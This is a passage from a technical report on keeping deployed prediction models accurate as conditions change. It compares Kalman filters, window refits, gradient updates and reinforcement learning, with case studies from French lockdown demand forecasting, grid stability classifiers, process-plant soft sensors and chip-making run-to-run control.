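Here the matrix P describes the uncertainty about the coefficients (it is unrelated to the P in the bound above), σ² is the noise in demand, and Q is how much the coefficients may change in one step. The gain K sets how far one error moves each coefficient, and it is large when the uncertainty about the coefficients is large compared with the noise.

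For example, a model with a single coefficient might estimate a level at 100, with P = 1, σ² = 9 and Q = 0.1. When a measurement of 90 arrives, the gain is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the estimate moves to 99. The new P is 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, so the gain stays at 0.1 and the filter is equivalent to exponential forgetting with γ = 0.90.

The Kalman filter is more flexible when the model has several coefficients, because each can have its own value in Q. The estimated effect of temperature can then change slowly while that of yesterday's demand changes quickly. An operator who knows that conditions have just changed can also raise Q for a single step. In the example, setting Q to 9 for one step raises P to 9.9, so the next measurement closes 52% of the remaining gap instead of 10%. Obst and colleagues made such an adjustment at the start of the French lockdown.

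The filter needs only one labelled outcome per step, but Q is hard to choose. Obst and colleagues allowed 31 values for each of the ten entries, which gives about 800 trillion combinations, so they searched by changing one entry at a time. A Q that suits quiet years typically makes the filter adapt too slowly in a crisis. The shapes of the effects don't change, so earlier checks on them still apply, but the team has to retest the whole filter, with its chosen Q, on a replay of past years.

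### Refitting on a sliding window

A sliding-window refit re-estimates every coefficient using only the latest W labelled cases. It can correct for changes that recalibration cannot, such as a fall in risk for one patient group but not another. However, it needs far more data than recalibration because each refit discards the previous estimates.

Clinical studies are fairly consistent on this. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating method it tested beat leaving the model unchanged, but refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. In simulations for *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, there were often too few new patients to fit a model at all. Adding data from earlier patients helps, but it causes the dilution described earlier.

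Bayesian updating is a middle course that starts from the old coefficients and moves them only as far as the new evidence warrants, so it can work with small samples. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a version with performance guarantees, because frequent updating can cause overfitting. Ma and colleagues did not include a Bayesian method in their comparison, so their poor results for refitting are not evidence against Bayesian updating.

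The team has to test each refit in full, like any other candidate version. When a refit fails, the usual cause is a data window too short to include important conditions, such as a winter.

### Gradient updates to a network's weights

A neural network may have thousands or millions of weights, far too many to fit again after each new outcome. Engineers instead move the existing weights a little,

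θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the error on the newest labelled cases, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. One labelled batch is enough to make an update, which is also a danger. Miao and colleagues found that several steps on the same batch fitted the network too closely to that batch, and therefore took only one.

Label delay is a particular problem for networks that predict many steps at once. A network that forecasts the next 24 hours can train only on forecasts at least 24 hours old, because newer ones still lack part of their outcome. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, compared training under this delay with an impossible version that immediately received the full outcome of the previous step's forecast. The delayed version had about twice the error on average. That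 overstates the effect of delay, because with a 24-step horizon the impossible version had already trained on 23 of the 24 values it was about to predict. The most affected network was a large ensemble, which Zhao and Shen believe overfitted the new samples.

Gradient updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities described earlier for a language model, because the same weights serve old and new conditions. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, trained forecasting models on four datasets in turn. On artificial wave patterns, a small network's error on the second dataset rose from 0.33 to 2.86 after it trained on the third. Forgetting was milder on French energy data, where large pre-trained models forgot less than the small network. With replay, which adds stored inputs together with the network's own earlier outputs to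 its training, the small network matched the large models by the end of the sequence. These sequences were a severe test, because few deployed models have to switch between tasks as different as forecasting solar output, a single household and wind power.

He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, studied a more ordinary case. They trained networks for 95 generators and loads in a regional grid on about 104 days of data, updated them over the next 570 days, and then tested their forecasts on one further month. Some of the updates used replay. Others added a penalty,

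(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much it mattered for earlier data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best replay method, which generated artificial old samples, preserved the most earlier learning. Its error on the first 104 days rose by 34%, while the error of the penalty methods roughly tripled. But the penalty methods forecast the final month better, with an average error of 0.135 to 0.140 of each unit's capacity, compared with 0.152 for the best replay method and 0.165 for networks that were never updated. The relation between weather and power had probably changed, so part of what replay preserved was out of date. However, a single test month is not enough to measure how much forgetting would worsen forecasts when other seasons return. Adaptation was also slow, because each update waited for at least 3,000 unusual samples,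 which take a month or more to collect at one every 15 minutes.

Because any weight may have changed, a team has to retest the whole network on both old and new conditions. Some of this testing can be automated. In *Adaptive Online Learning with LSTM Networks for Energy Price Prediction*, Salihoglu, Ahmed and Asadi (2025) made each update on a temporary copy and kept it only if it reduced the error on a validation set by a minimum amount. On Californian electricity prices, the mean absolute error was 3.4% lower than without updates and the mean squared error 23% lower, so most of the benefit came from avoiding large errors. If the validation set predates a real change in conditions, the check will reject the updates the model most needs.

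### Reinforcement learning during operation

A system that forecasts electricity demand can later observe the actual demand, whatever it predicted, but a system that chooses actions observes only what followed the action it took. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that selects actions, so that actions followed by a high score (the reward) become more likely. It learns from the situation, the action and the reward, and must occasionally try other actions to find out whether they are better.

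Data from a deployed policy are harder to use because, as Behdin and colleagues note, the policy changes its own surroundings. When Lyft's system assigns a driver, that driver moves, and the next matching problem is different. With policy gradients, a common family of methods, data collected under the old policy also become stale after every update. Such a system therefore needs a constant supply of fresh and trustworthy rewards, which few plants or hospitals have.

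Low-risk health apps are an exception. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials, Oralytics and MiWaves, in which an algorithm learned when to send participants a prompt. Staff or software checked that the probability of sending a prompt stayed within set bounds and that nobody received far too many or too few. Neither trial broke these limits. The faults that occurred were in the surrounding software. In MiWaves, a server ran out of memory, and one participant received the decision meant for another after staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's records.

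A team cannot test each new policy before use, so it has to test the learning rule, the limits on actions and the software around them. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* adds that changing the algorithm after a preregistered trial has begun endangers the trial's validity, so this testing has to come first. The typical failure is a reward that no longer measures what people want. If a factory rewards throughput and the sensor that counts defects degrades, the policy will learn to increase throughput even when more of the products are defective.

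### Failures common to all the options

Every method that favours recent data loses information about rare conditions. With daily data and γ = 0.95, an observation from 90 days ago has 1% of the weight of today's. Last winter's cold spell has almost none, so the correction learned in mild weather may be wrong on the first freezing day. Replay helps, as does keeping the reference version running so that operators can compare it with the updated version when unusual conditions return.

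An adaptive model also adjusts to a faulty sensor as readily as to a real change. If true demand is 100 and a broken meter starts to read 90, an estimate with γ = 0.95 falls to 94.9 after 14 readings. The error measured against the meter has then halved, so a chart of forecast errors shows improvement while the forecasts get worse. Oralytics stored malformed sensor data without learning from them, which is sensible but does not catch a wrong value in the correct format. To catch one, a team needs a second measurement or a physical check, such as whether metered demand agrees with metered generation.

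Updates can become unstable when the data contain little new information, even if there are plenty of records. If a plant holds one temperature for 90 days, its records contain no new information about the effect of temperature, but forgetting continues to discount the old records that did. In the analysis by Goel and colleagues, the uncertainty about such an effect grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. At γ = 0.95, it is a hundred times larger after 90 steps. When the temperature finally changes, one noisy measurement can throw the coefficient far off. Engineers call this windup. Small prediction errors don't rule it out, since Goel and colleagues show that in noise-free data the errors shrink to zero even when the inputs lack variety. Their remedy is to forget only in directions where new information has arrived. A simpler precaution is to pause updates while the inputs barely vary.

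### Matching the option to the problem

The table is a starting point, with rows ordered by how much of the model changes, from least to most. If two rows fit, the higher one is usually better because it needs less data and keeps more of the existing test evidence valid.

| Speed and kind of change | Label delay | Consequence of an error | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change in overall level, ranking still good | Weeks or months | Serious, but staff review decisions | Recalibrate the output in tested steps |
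| Sudden or gradual, and several fixed models with different errors are available | Hours to a few days | Costly, but staff can correct it | Correct and reweight the fixed models |
| Sudden or gradual, in a few known effects | Hours to a few days | Costly, but staff can correct it | Track those coefficients with a Kalman filter |
| Gradual, in many relations at once | Short compared with the window | Serious, with time to test each version | Refit on a sliding window |
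| Gradual and too complex for a few coefficients | Short compared with the change | Moderate, with a fallback ready | Gradient updates with replay and a validation check |
| Continual, and partly caused by the system's own actions | Seconds to hours | Small and reversible | Reinforcement learning within fixed limits on actions |
| Faster than outcomes arrive | Longer than the tolerable delay | Serious | No learning from outcomes: a locked model with a fallback or a human decision |

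## Power grids: forecasting and control after sudden change

The time available to a grid operator varies widely by task. When lightning strikes a power line, protection relays detect the fault within milliseconds, and circuit breakers usually disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. If a power station fails, other generators and batteries have seconds to raise their output before the grid's frequency falls too far. Dispatch, which sets how much each power station produces, runs every few minutes. Operators forecast demand a day ahead, partly because some power stations need hours to start.

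Learned models are used mostly at the slow end of this range. Protection and frequency control normally follow fixed settings and formulas, which engineers choose and test in advance because nobody can check a decision made in milliseconds. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, describes three tools that do not control equipment in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Two are learned forecasting tools that ERCOT already uses. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead. The third tool, which was still in development, was meant to find the faulty input data behind abnormal market prices, because ERCOT's hand-written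 rules could leave errors undetected for more than six months.

### The Kalman filter in the French lockdown

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, relies on a kind of demand model that usually has an error of around 1%. In the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown, the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues tested how much of that correction their Kalman filter could have made.

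From 16 March to 15 April, the unadapted model had an average error of 4.8%. A filter tuned on data from before the lockdown had an error of 3.7%, and one that also made a single large adjustment on the first day had an error of 2.7%. Over the next seven weeks, the errors were 3.1%, 1.9% and 1.6% respectively. Knowing the date of the break therefore helped most in the first month, when errors were largest. Many other changes are not announced as a lockdown is, so operators would not know when to make the large adjustment.

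Obst and colleagues also used human knowledge that no filter could have extracted from French data. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they transferred the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, the resulting forecasts had a root mean squared error (RMSE, an average that gives large misses extra weight) of 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the filter given the lockdown date and 3,005 MW for the unadapted model. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the adjusted model's average error was 6.1%, about twice that of the unadapted model.

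The other idea was to forecast every day as if it were a Saturday, since the daily demand curve had come to look like a Saturday's. Used alone, this forecast was less accurate than the unadapted model. But it predicted too little demand while the other models predicted too much, and adding it to a weighted combination reduced the first month's error from 3.0% to 2.5%. A forecasting team can add such a guess within hours of a crisis, and the weights will limit its effect if it is wrong.

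A later version of the filter estimates from the data how fast its coefficients should change, so nobody has to supply a date. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how this approach was used to win a forecasting contest in January and February 2021. Each morning, contestants predicted every hour of the next day's demand, 16 to 40 hours ahead, for an undisclosed place with an average demand of 1.1 GW. They had to rely on weather forecasts, whose temperatures were off by 3.0°C on average. A statistical correction reduced that error to 1.7°C. Adjusting a neural network's demand forecasts for its errors over the latest 24 available hours cut its mean absolute error by 57% in the contest period. The team changed its method by trial and error during the contest and improved the self-tuning filter afterwards, so the published results are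 not purely a record of live forecasting.

### Sixteen memory lengths

Wang and colleagues gave their method no lockdown dates or information about government policy. They had trained its seven fixed forecasters on French data from 2012 to 2018. One repeated the previous day's demand. The others were a linear regression, two ensembles of decision trees, two neural networks and an additive model similar to EDF's. The test ran for 746 days, from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, and included 56 days of lockdown. Each day the method made a forecast, received the true demand and updated its corrections. It used one correction for each of the 15 memory lengths described earlier, and a sixteenth with no forgetting.

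The table gives the RMSE in megawatts for each period.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | Afterwards (249 days) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed model (additive) | 946.6 | 3,201.3 | 1,076.2 | 1,298.3 |
| Weighted average of the seven fixed models | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Pre-trained model, given all past days afresh each day | 670.3 | 2,943.6 | 687.4 | 1,036.2 |
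| The same, with an index of government restrictions | 668.0 | 1,132.6 | 699.5 | 723.4 |
| Full method with 16 corrections | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

Over the whole test, the full method's error was 34.7% lower than that of the weighted average of the fixed models. It was 9.8% lower before the lockdown, 55.7% lower during it and 36.1% lower afterwards. The full method's error was still 74% higher during the lockdown than before it. The six trained models did so badly in those weeks that repeating the previous day's demand, by far the worst method in normal times, beat all of them with an error of 2,626 MW.

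The third and fourth rows suggest that faster retraining would not have been enough. They show results for TabICL, a model pre-trained on many kinds of table that makes predictions by comparing a new case with labelled examples. Every day, Wang and colleagues gave it all the demand data up to that point, which is close to retraining daily with no pipeline delay. It still failed in the lockdown, because years of older data far outnumbered the few weeks of data from the new conditions, and nothing in its inputs distinguished the two. When it also received a daily index of how strict government restrictions were, its lockdown error fell by more than 60%. The index did not help before or after the lockdown. An operator who knows the cause of a change and can measure it may therefore gain almost as much by adding an input as by adapting the model.

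The choice of correction method mattered less than having a fast one. When Wang and colleagues replaced their 16 corrections with the self-tuning Kalman filter, the error was 680.5 MW overall and 1,185.3 MW in the lockdown, only slightly higher than with their own method. The corrections also took little computing time, since a desktop computer replayed all 746 days in under ten seconds.

Live forecasting is harder than this test. All the methods used actual temperatures, which no operator has in advance. The target was average daily demand, so errors at different hours could cancel out. The method also had all of yesterday's demand data before it forecast today's, whereas an operator forecasting tomorrow's demand at nine in the morning has data for only part of today. The seven models' training data included nothing from after 2018, although an operator would probably have retrained them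 at least once by March 2020. The 34.7% figure is therefore a generous estimate of what the corrections would add to a well-maintained system.

Wang and colleagues resampled the test in two-week blocks to check whether chance could explain the overall improvement. The improvement was 348 MW, with a 95% interval of 186 to 528 MW. This interval accounts for chance variation between days, but the test contained only one lockdown, so resampling cannot show how the method would perform after a different kind of break, such as a sudden fall in industrial demand.

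### Forecast errors with real weather forecasts

*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) applies the self-tuning filter to French demand 24 hours ahead, using forecast temperatures. Dumas works for RTE, the French transmission grid operator, and Thorey for Enedis, which runs most of the local networks. The paper makes one demand forecast from each of three weather forecasts, whose temperatures typically differed from one another by 0.6 to 0.7°C. The demand forecast based on the best single weather forecast had an RMSE of 1,112 MW in 2023 and 1,000 MW in 2024. Averaging the three demand forecasts equally reduced the errors to 1,097 and 957 MW, and more elaborate weights improved them very little.

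These errors are larger than the 579 MW in the table above, even though 2023 and 2024 had no lockdown. Part of the difference comes from the weather forecasts and part from predicting individual times of day rather than a daily average. De Vilmarest and colleagues did not include an unadapted model, so their figures show how accurate an adaptive system can be on this grid but not how much adaptation contributes to that accuracy.

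They also used the spread between the three demand forecasts, each based on a different weather forecast, to set the width of the predicted range, because true demand is harder to predict when those forecasts lie far apart. Compared with using one weather forecast and the filter's own estimate of uncertainty, this improved the error measure by 21% at the extreme low end of the range (the 1% level) and by 17% at the extreme high end (the 99% level). An operator deciding how much spare generation to hold cares more about these extremes than about the average error.

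Several changes are now affecting demand at once, though they are slower than a lockdown. The French model lets the effect of temperature change over the years, which matters as more homes heat with electricity. It includes cloud cover partly because households with solar panels draw more from the grid on dull days. In Britain, solar power was the largest of the influences NESO named on its unusually large forecast errors in July 2026. In Texas, batteries and large flexible loads respond to prices and can change their behaviour within minutes, so ERCOT forecasts them separately. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid sometimes changes very quickly.

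Some of these changes need no adaptive method. If a 300 MW data centre connects to the grid on a known date, the operator can add its expected demand to the forecast from the first day. A filter would need days or weeks of errors to estimate this increase, and might attribute part of it to the weather. Adaptation is more useful for unmeasured quantities, such as how heavily the owner will use the data centre.

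### Days with few precedents

Heatwaves and cold spells end before a filter has learned much from them. The useful data come from earlier extreme days, but these may be years apart, and a filter with a short memory will have discarded that data.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, trained a neural network to find that evidence. For each day it has to forecast, the network receives a set of past days with their outcomes. It gives past day i a score sᵢ for its similarity to the target day and then a weight

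wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ).

A small τ concentrates nearly all the weight on the most similar days, while a large τ spreads it almost evenly. (This τ is unrelated to label delay.) The network's parameters stay fixed during use, and only the past days it receives can change.

On extreme days from the PJM grid, the new method's mean squared error was about 4% lower than the next best method's, which gives all past days equal weight. On older data from New England it was about 9% lower. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 22%, which the results table does not support, and the difference on PJM data is smaller than the variation between runs. Hu and colleagues compared the method only with close relatives, namely neural processes and a Gaussian process, so the test does not show whether it would beat an operator's existing model. They defined an extreme day as one whose demand curve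 is unusually different from those of the seven days on either side, which could be true of a public holiday as easily as a heatwave.

Weighting past days by similarity can work for a heatwave if the data include several earlier ones, but it could hardly work for the first lockdown, because no earlier day was similar in the relevant respects. TabICL also relies on similar past cases, and it failed in March 2020 until it received an input describing the restrictions. A team could reasonably run both kinds of method, with similarity weighting for rare weather and fast corrections for unprecedented conditions.

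### When a line is switched out

Besides forecasting demand, operators have to know whether the grid would survive a fault. After a short circuit, generators can fall out of step or voltages can fail to recover, and either can cause a blackout. Engineers check this with simulations that solve the grid's equations in small time steps. Simulating every possible fault on a large grid takes too long to do in real time, so researchers train classifiers on simulated faults to predict the result in a fraction of a second.

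*Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) explains why a classifier that predicts whether a grid will survive a fault can fail suddenly. The outcome depends on the grid's current state X (power flows, voltages and so on) and on its layout and the fault, together called Φ. A classifier trained on one layout, with Φ constant, learns to predict the outcome from X alone. When an operator switches out a line, Φ changes, and the same X can lead to a different outcome. This concept drift takes effect as soon as the switch opens.

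Such layout changes are also frequent. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment*, cite an average of more than ten a day in Chinese power systems and 5 to 20 a day in France. They simulated faults on part of a real provincial grid in southern China. Their classifiers used half a second of measurements, taken after protection had cleared a fault, to predict whether voltages would recover. One set of cases used the normal layout. In a second set, one or two of five chosen lines were out of service, and the classifiers had trained on similar cases. In a third set, one or two of five other lines were out, and the training data included no such outages.

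| Classifier | Accuracy, normal layout | Accuracy, familiar changes | Accuracy, unfamiliar changes | Unstable cases missed, unfamiliar changes (of 769) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 94.4% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 127 |
| Recurrent neural network | 97.1% | 95.8% | 93.3% | 77 |
| Graph network with a preset layout | 99.2% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 37 |
| Graph network that infers connections from measurements | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 22 |

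Every classifier lost accuracy on unfamiliar layouts. The decision tree missed one unstable case in six, and even the best network missed 22 unstable cases. The training data already included cases with some lines switched out, so a classifier trained only on the normal layout would probably do worse. Another graph network, fine-tuned on a few samples from the new layouts, did nearly as well as the best network, missing 25 cases, but someone has to generate the samples and repeat the tuning after each change.

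Half of the test cases were unstable, a far higher share than on a real grid. The best network raised 14 false alarms in 770 stable cases, or 1.8%. If only one real fault in 100 led to instability, 10,000 faults would produce about 97 correct alarms and 180 false ones. Roughly two out of three alarms would then be false, despite the network's accuracy of nearly 98%.

Some networks cope better with new grid layouts. The survey *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that locates faults on a 123-node test grid and stayed accurate after unfamiliar layout changes without retraining. Locating a fault that has already happened may be easier than predicting how the whole grid will respond to it. Applying a model to an entirely different grid is harder still. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) reports a stability classifier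 that was about 92% accurate on two grids whose labels were used in training, but only 67.8% accurate on a third whose labels were not. It caught practically every unstable case on the third grid, so nearly all of its errors there were false alarms.

Retraining after a layout change has a big advantage over retraining a demand forecast, because the operator knows about planned switching in advance and doesn't have to detect it. Simulation also supplies the labels, so nobody has to wait for a real blackout. The delay is therefore mostly computing time. Arowolo and colleagues report that one simulation of their 68-node test grid takes 0.2 seconds. At that speed, a typical training set of 12,000 simulations for each of 22 faults takes about 15 hours on one processor core, while ten layout changes a day arrive 2.4 hours apart on average. A computer with 64 cores would finish in about 15 minutes,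 but a real grid can have hundreds or thousands of faults to check, and each simulation takes longer.

One solution is a model that needs fewer simulations. Arowolo and colleagues used TabPFN, another pre-trained model that learns from labelled examples without changing its parameters. For a new fault, ten labelled simulations were enough to match the best result that any conventional transfer method could have achieved. Ten simulations take two seconds to compute, at 0.2 seconds each. The model did less well when the new fault was in a part of the grid where it had no earlier examples. It also missed more dangerous cases when samples were small, recognising 81% of insecure states with 120 simulations per fault and 96% with 12,000. These tests varied the fault but not the starting layout, so they are only indirect evidence about switching.

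Methods of this kind fall between a locked model and an adapting one, because the parameters never change but the answers depend on the examples supplied with each question. A test result therefore applies only to the model with the set of examples used in the test, and a team that replaces the examples after every switching operation has to check the model with the new set each time.

### Emergency control and who decides

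Operators can act on a stability warning only if it arrives early enough. Checks made before any fault run minutes to hours ahead, which gives operators time to change the dispatch and move the grid to a safer state. A classifier that uses measurements taken after a fault, such as the one Deng and colleagues tested, produces a result half a second after protection has cleared the fault. Waiting a full second for more measurements raised the accuracy only from 99.2% to 99.4%. A voltage collapse can take only seconds, so no operator could respond to that warning in time. To be useful, it would have to trigger an automatic action, such as disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid.

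Reinforcement learning would go further and learn which action to take. Researchers train it on simulated grids, where they can repeat an emergency thousands of times without hurting anyone. ERCOT lists frequency control, voltage control and blackout recovery among the possible uses of reinforcement learning in the power industry, but does not report any of these uses on its own grid. Its ideas for future work there are mostly forecasts, anomaly detection and faster versions of existing grid calculations. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

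The argument for a learned policy is that fixed emergency settings also go out of date. A rule that disconnects a particular district when voltage drops made sense when the district only consumed power. If the district now has rooftop solar panels, disconnecting it at noon may remove generation and make the shortage worse. A policy that considers current conditions could choose a better district to disconnect.

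But the policy would have the same trouble with new layouts as the classifiers, and a wrong action would cut off customers. It also could not learn much in service, because a region might have only one serious voltage emergency a year, and trying an unfamiliar action during one would be reckless. The realistic option is a locked policy that engineers retrain and test in simulation, with the existing fixed rules as a fallback. Its quality would depend on how well the simulator represents the grid, including millions of motors and solar inverters that nobody measures individually.

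For now, engineers decide in advance what the automatic systems will do, and operators make the slower decisions themselves. ERCOT suggests that language models could recommend emergency actions to operators, such as disconnecting load, but warns that the models' unreliability limits their use in critical applications. A stability classifier can already help within this arrangement by choosing which faults to simulate in full. A false alarm then only uses some extra computing time, so an operator can set the classifier to flag every doubtful case. Even the classifier that was 67.8% accurate on an unfamiliar grid might be useful in that role, because it missed almost no unstable cases.

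## Factories and process plants: correcting models between laboratory measurements

A process plant slowly stops matching the model fitted to it. Deposits build up in a heat exchanger (fouling), so the same flow of steam delivers less heat. Catalysts lose activity over months, and a new shipment of crude oil or ore differs from the last. In a machine shop, a cutting edge wears down and the parts come out slightly too large. Maintenance reverses much of this within days, so a long gradual drift often ends in a jump. *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) also lists seasonal effects among the causes of drift. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) reports a questionnaire on practical problems with such models, and changes in process characteristics and operating conditions come first in its list.

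Label delay makes these changes harder to correct, because a plant keeps producing while its laboratory analyses the last sample.

### Soft sensors and the running offset

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quality that isn't measured continuously, such as product purity, from instrument readings taken every few seconds, such as temperatures, pressures and flows. Operators and controllers act on the estimate between laboratory samples. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), new sampling, analysis and retraining take hours or days, during which a biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

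The simplest remedy keeps the model fixed and adds an offset c to its output. When a laboratory result z arrives, the software updates

c ← c + w(z − ŷ),

where ŷ is the corrected estimate for the moment when someone took the sample, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the soft sensor showed a purity of 95.0% at 08:00, and at noon the laboratory reports 94.2% for the 08:00 sample. With w = 0.5, the offset moves down by 0.4 points. The timing is easy to get wrong. If operators raised the temperature during the morning, the soft sensor might show 96.0% by noon, and software that compared the laboratory result with the noon estimate would find an error of 1.8 points instead of 0.8.

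A weight of 1 removes a real offset at the first sample, but it also passes each laboratory error in full into every estimate until the next sample. If those errors are independent, a weight of 0.3 cuts their effect to 42%, but it also corrects real offsets more slowly. With a sample every eight hours, about a third of a sudden offset remains a day later.

An offset can only correct an error that is the same under all operating conditions. If fouling makes the estimate 0.2 points too high at low throughput and 1.0 points too high at full throughput, an offset learned at one throughput is wrong at the other, so the team has to let the model's coefficients change.

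### Windows, recursive regression and similar past cases

A moving window refits the coefficients on the latest laboratory results. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) points out that this works only if the laboratory keeps measuring, which a soft sensor was partly meant to avoid. Three samples a day give 90 cases in a month, fewer than four for each coefficient of a model with 24 inputs, and many of those inputs rise and fall together. Partial least squares eases both problems by compressing the inputs into a few combinations chosen for their relation to the outcome. Recursive partial least squares, which the same paper calls one of the simpler and more widely used methods for adaptive soft sensors, updates this regression after every result and uses a forgetting factor to give old results less weight.

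Just-in-time models, by contrast, keep the old records. For each new estimate, the software looks up past cases with similar instrument readings, fits a small model to them, uses it once and discards it. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) also describes a version that keeps all past cases and weights them by similarity. When a plant goes back to a raw material it last used in spring, a just-in-time model can use the spring records at once, whereas a moving window would have dropped them. An ageing catalyst is harder to handle, because last year's readings can match today's even though the product was purer then. The team can solve this by adding the catalyst's age as an input.

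Engineers have used such methods in fermentation for decades. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025), a review, describes a 1997 neural network whose weights Syu and Hou kept adjusting on a moving window of data. It also describes a 2022 soft sensor that estimates the amount of yeast in a tank by combining three submodels, giving less weight to any that noise or sensor drift has made unreliable. Most published soft sensors are still fixed, however. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, found that less than a third were adaptive and that most of those used just-in-time models.

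### How much a better model helps

*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared six new soft sensor designs, each using 12 to 25 inputs, with a single-input reference sensor on one petrochemical unit. The new designs had similar root mean squared errors of 0.085 to 0.087, about a sixth to a fifth lower than the reference sensor's 0.105.

The new designs were better models than the old reference, but they needed bias correction almost as often, with a relative frequency of 86.6% to 90.1% against 91.0%. The paper cautiously suggests that updating the bias would be enough on this unit, without frequent changes to the sensor's structure, but it did not test bias correction against windows or just-in-time models. The figures come from 50 random splits of the records into training and test data. These splits mix early and late records, so the figures probably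 understate how fast each design would age.

### Run-to-run control in chip making

Chip factories correct the process itself using nearly the same arithmetic that a soft sensor's offset uses to correct an estimate. For example, a machine that polishes a layer off silicon wafers might have to remove T = 100 nanometres. An instrument measures how much it removed only after the batch is finished, so the controller leaves the recipe alone during a batch and changes the polishing time for the next one. Engineers call this run-to-run control.

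Suppose the machine removes y = α + βu, where u is the polishing time and α shifts as the pad wears. The controller's model has a fixed slope b and an estimated offset a. Before each batch it chooses the time that should hit the target,

u = (T − a)/b,

and after the measurement it updates the offset by a weighted average,

a ← (1 − w)a + w(y − bu).

The term y − bu is the offset that this batch implies. Because bu = T − a, it equals a + (y − T), so the update simplifies to a ← a + we, where e = y − T is the miss. Raising a by we shortens the next polishing time by we/b, which lowers the next result by (β/b)we. With ξ = β/b, the ratio of the machine's true response to the modelled one,

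next miss = (1 − wξ) × this miss.

The misses shrink towards zero only if 1 − wξ lies between −1 and 1, that is, if 0 < wξ < 2. If wξ is above 1, each correction overshoots and the next miss has the opposite sign. The table starts with a miss of 10 nanometres on a machine that responds 2.5 times as strongly as its model predicts.

| Weight w | 1 − wξ | First five misses, in nanometres |
|---|---|---|
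| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.3, 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.3, 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −1.25 | 10, −12.5, 15.6, −19.5, 24.4 |

If the modelled slope is right (ξ = 1), the controller converges with any weight up to 1, but a large weight makes it overcorrect for random misses. When the batches vary purely at random, w = 1 increases the standard deviation of the results by 41%, while w = 0.2 increases it by 5%. A small weight makes the controller lag behind steady wear. If wear shifts the result by 0.5 nanometres per batch, the miss settles at 0.5/(wξ), which is 2.5 nanometres for w = 0.2 and 1 nanometre for w = 0.5.

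Late measurements can make a controller correct the same error more than once. Suppose the slope is right, w = 0.7, and each result arrives only after two more batches have run. If the controller simply adds 0.7 times the newest known miss to its offset, misses that start at 10 nanometres run 10, 10, 10, 3, −4, −11, −13.1, and the swings slowly grow. The weighted average above avoids this if the software computes y − bu with the polishing time that the measured batch received. The misses are then 10, 10, 10, 3, 0.9, 0.3. When the slope is also wrong, late results can make even the weighted average unstable. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) treats delays that vary randomly between batches, and proves stability by constructing a measure of the error that shrinks on average with every batch.

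### Why steady operation yields uninformative data

A team needs to know ξ to choose w safely, but ξ is hard to estimate from ordinary production records. A controller is meant to keep the process steady, and the effects of inputs are hard to estimate when the inputs barely change, as in the earlier example of windup. Engineers call this lack of excitation.

Suppose a team uses n records to estimate how much purity changes per degree of temperature. The standard error of that slope is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the unexplained scatter in purity and s is the standard deviation of the temperature. With a scatter of 1 point, 100 records and a controller that keeps s at 0.1°C, the standard error is 1 point per degree, which is too large to detect a true effect of 0.5. If the temperature had varied with s = 2°C, the standard error would be 0.05. Reaching that precision with s at 0.1°C would take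 40,000 records, or more than 36 years of laboratory results at three a day.

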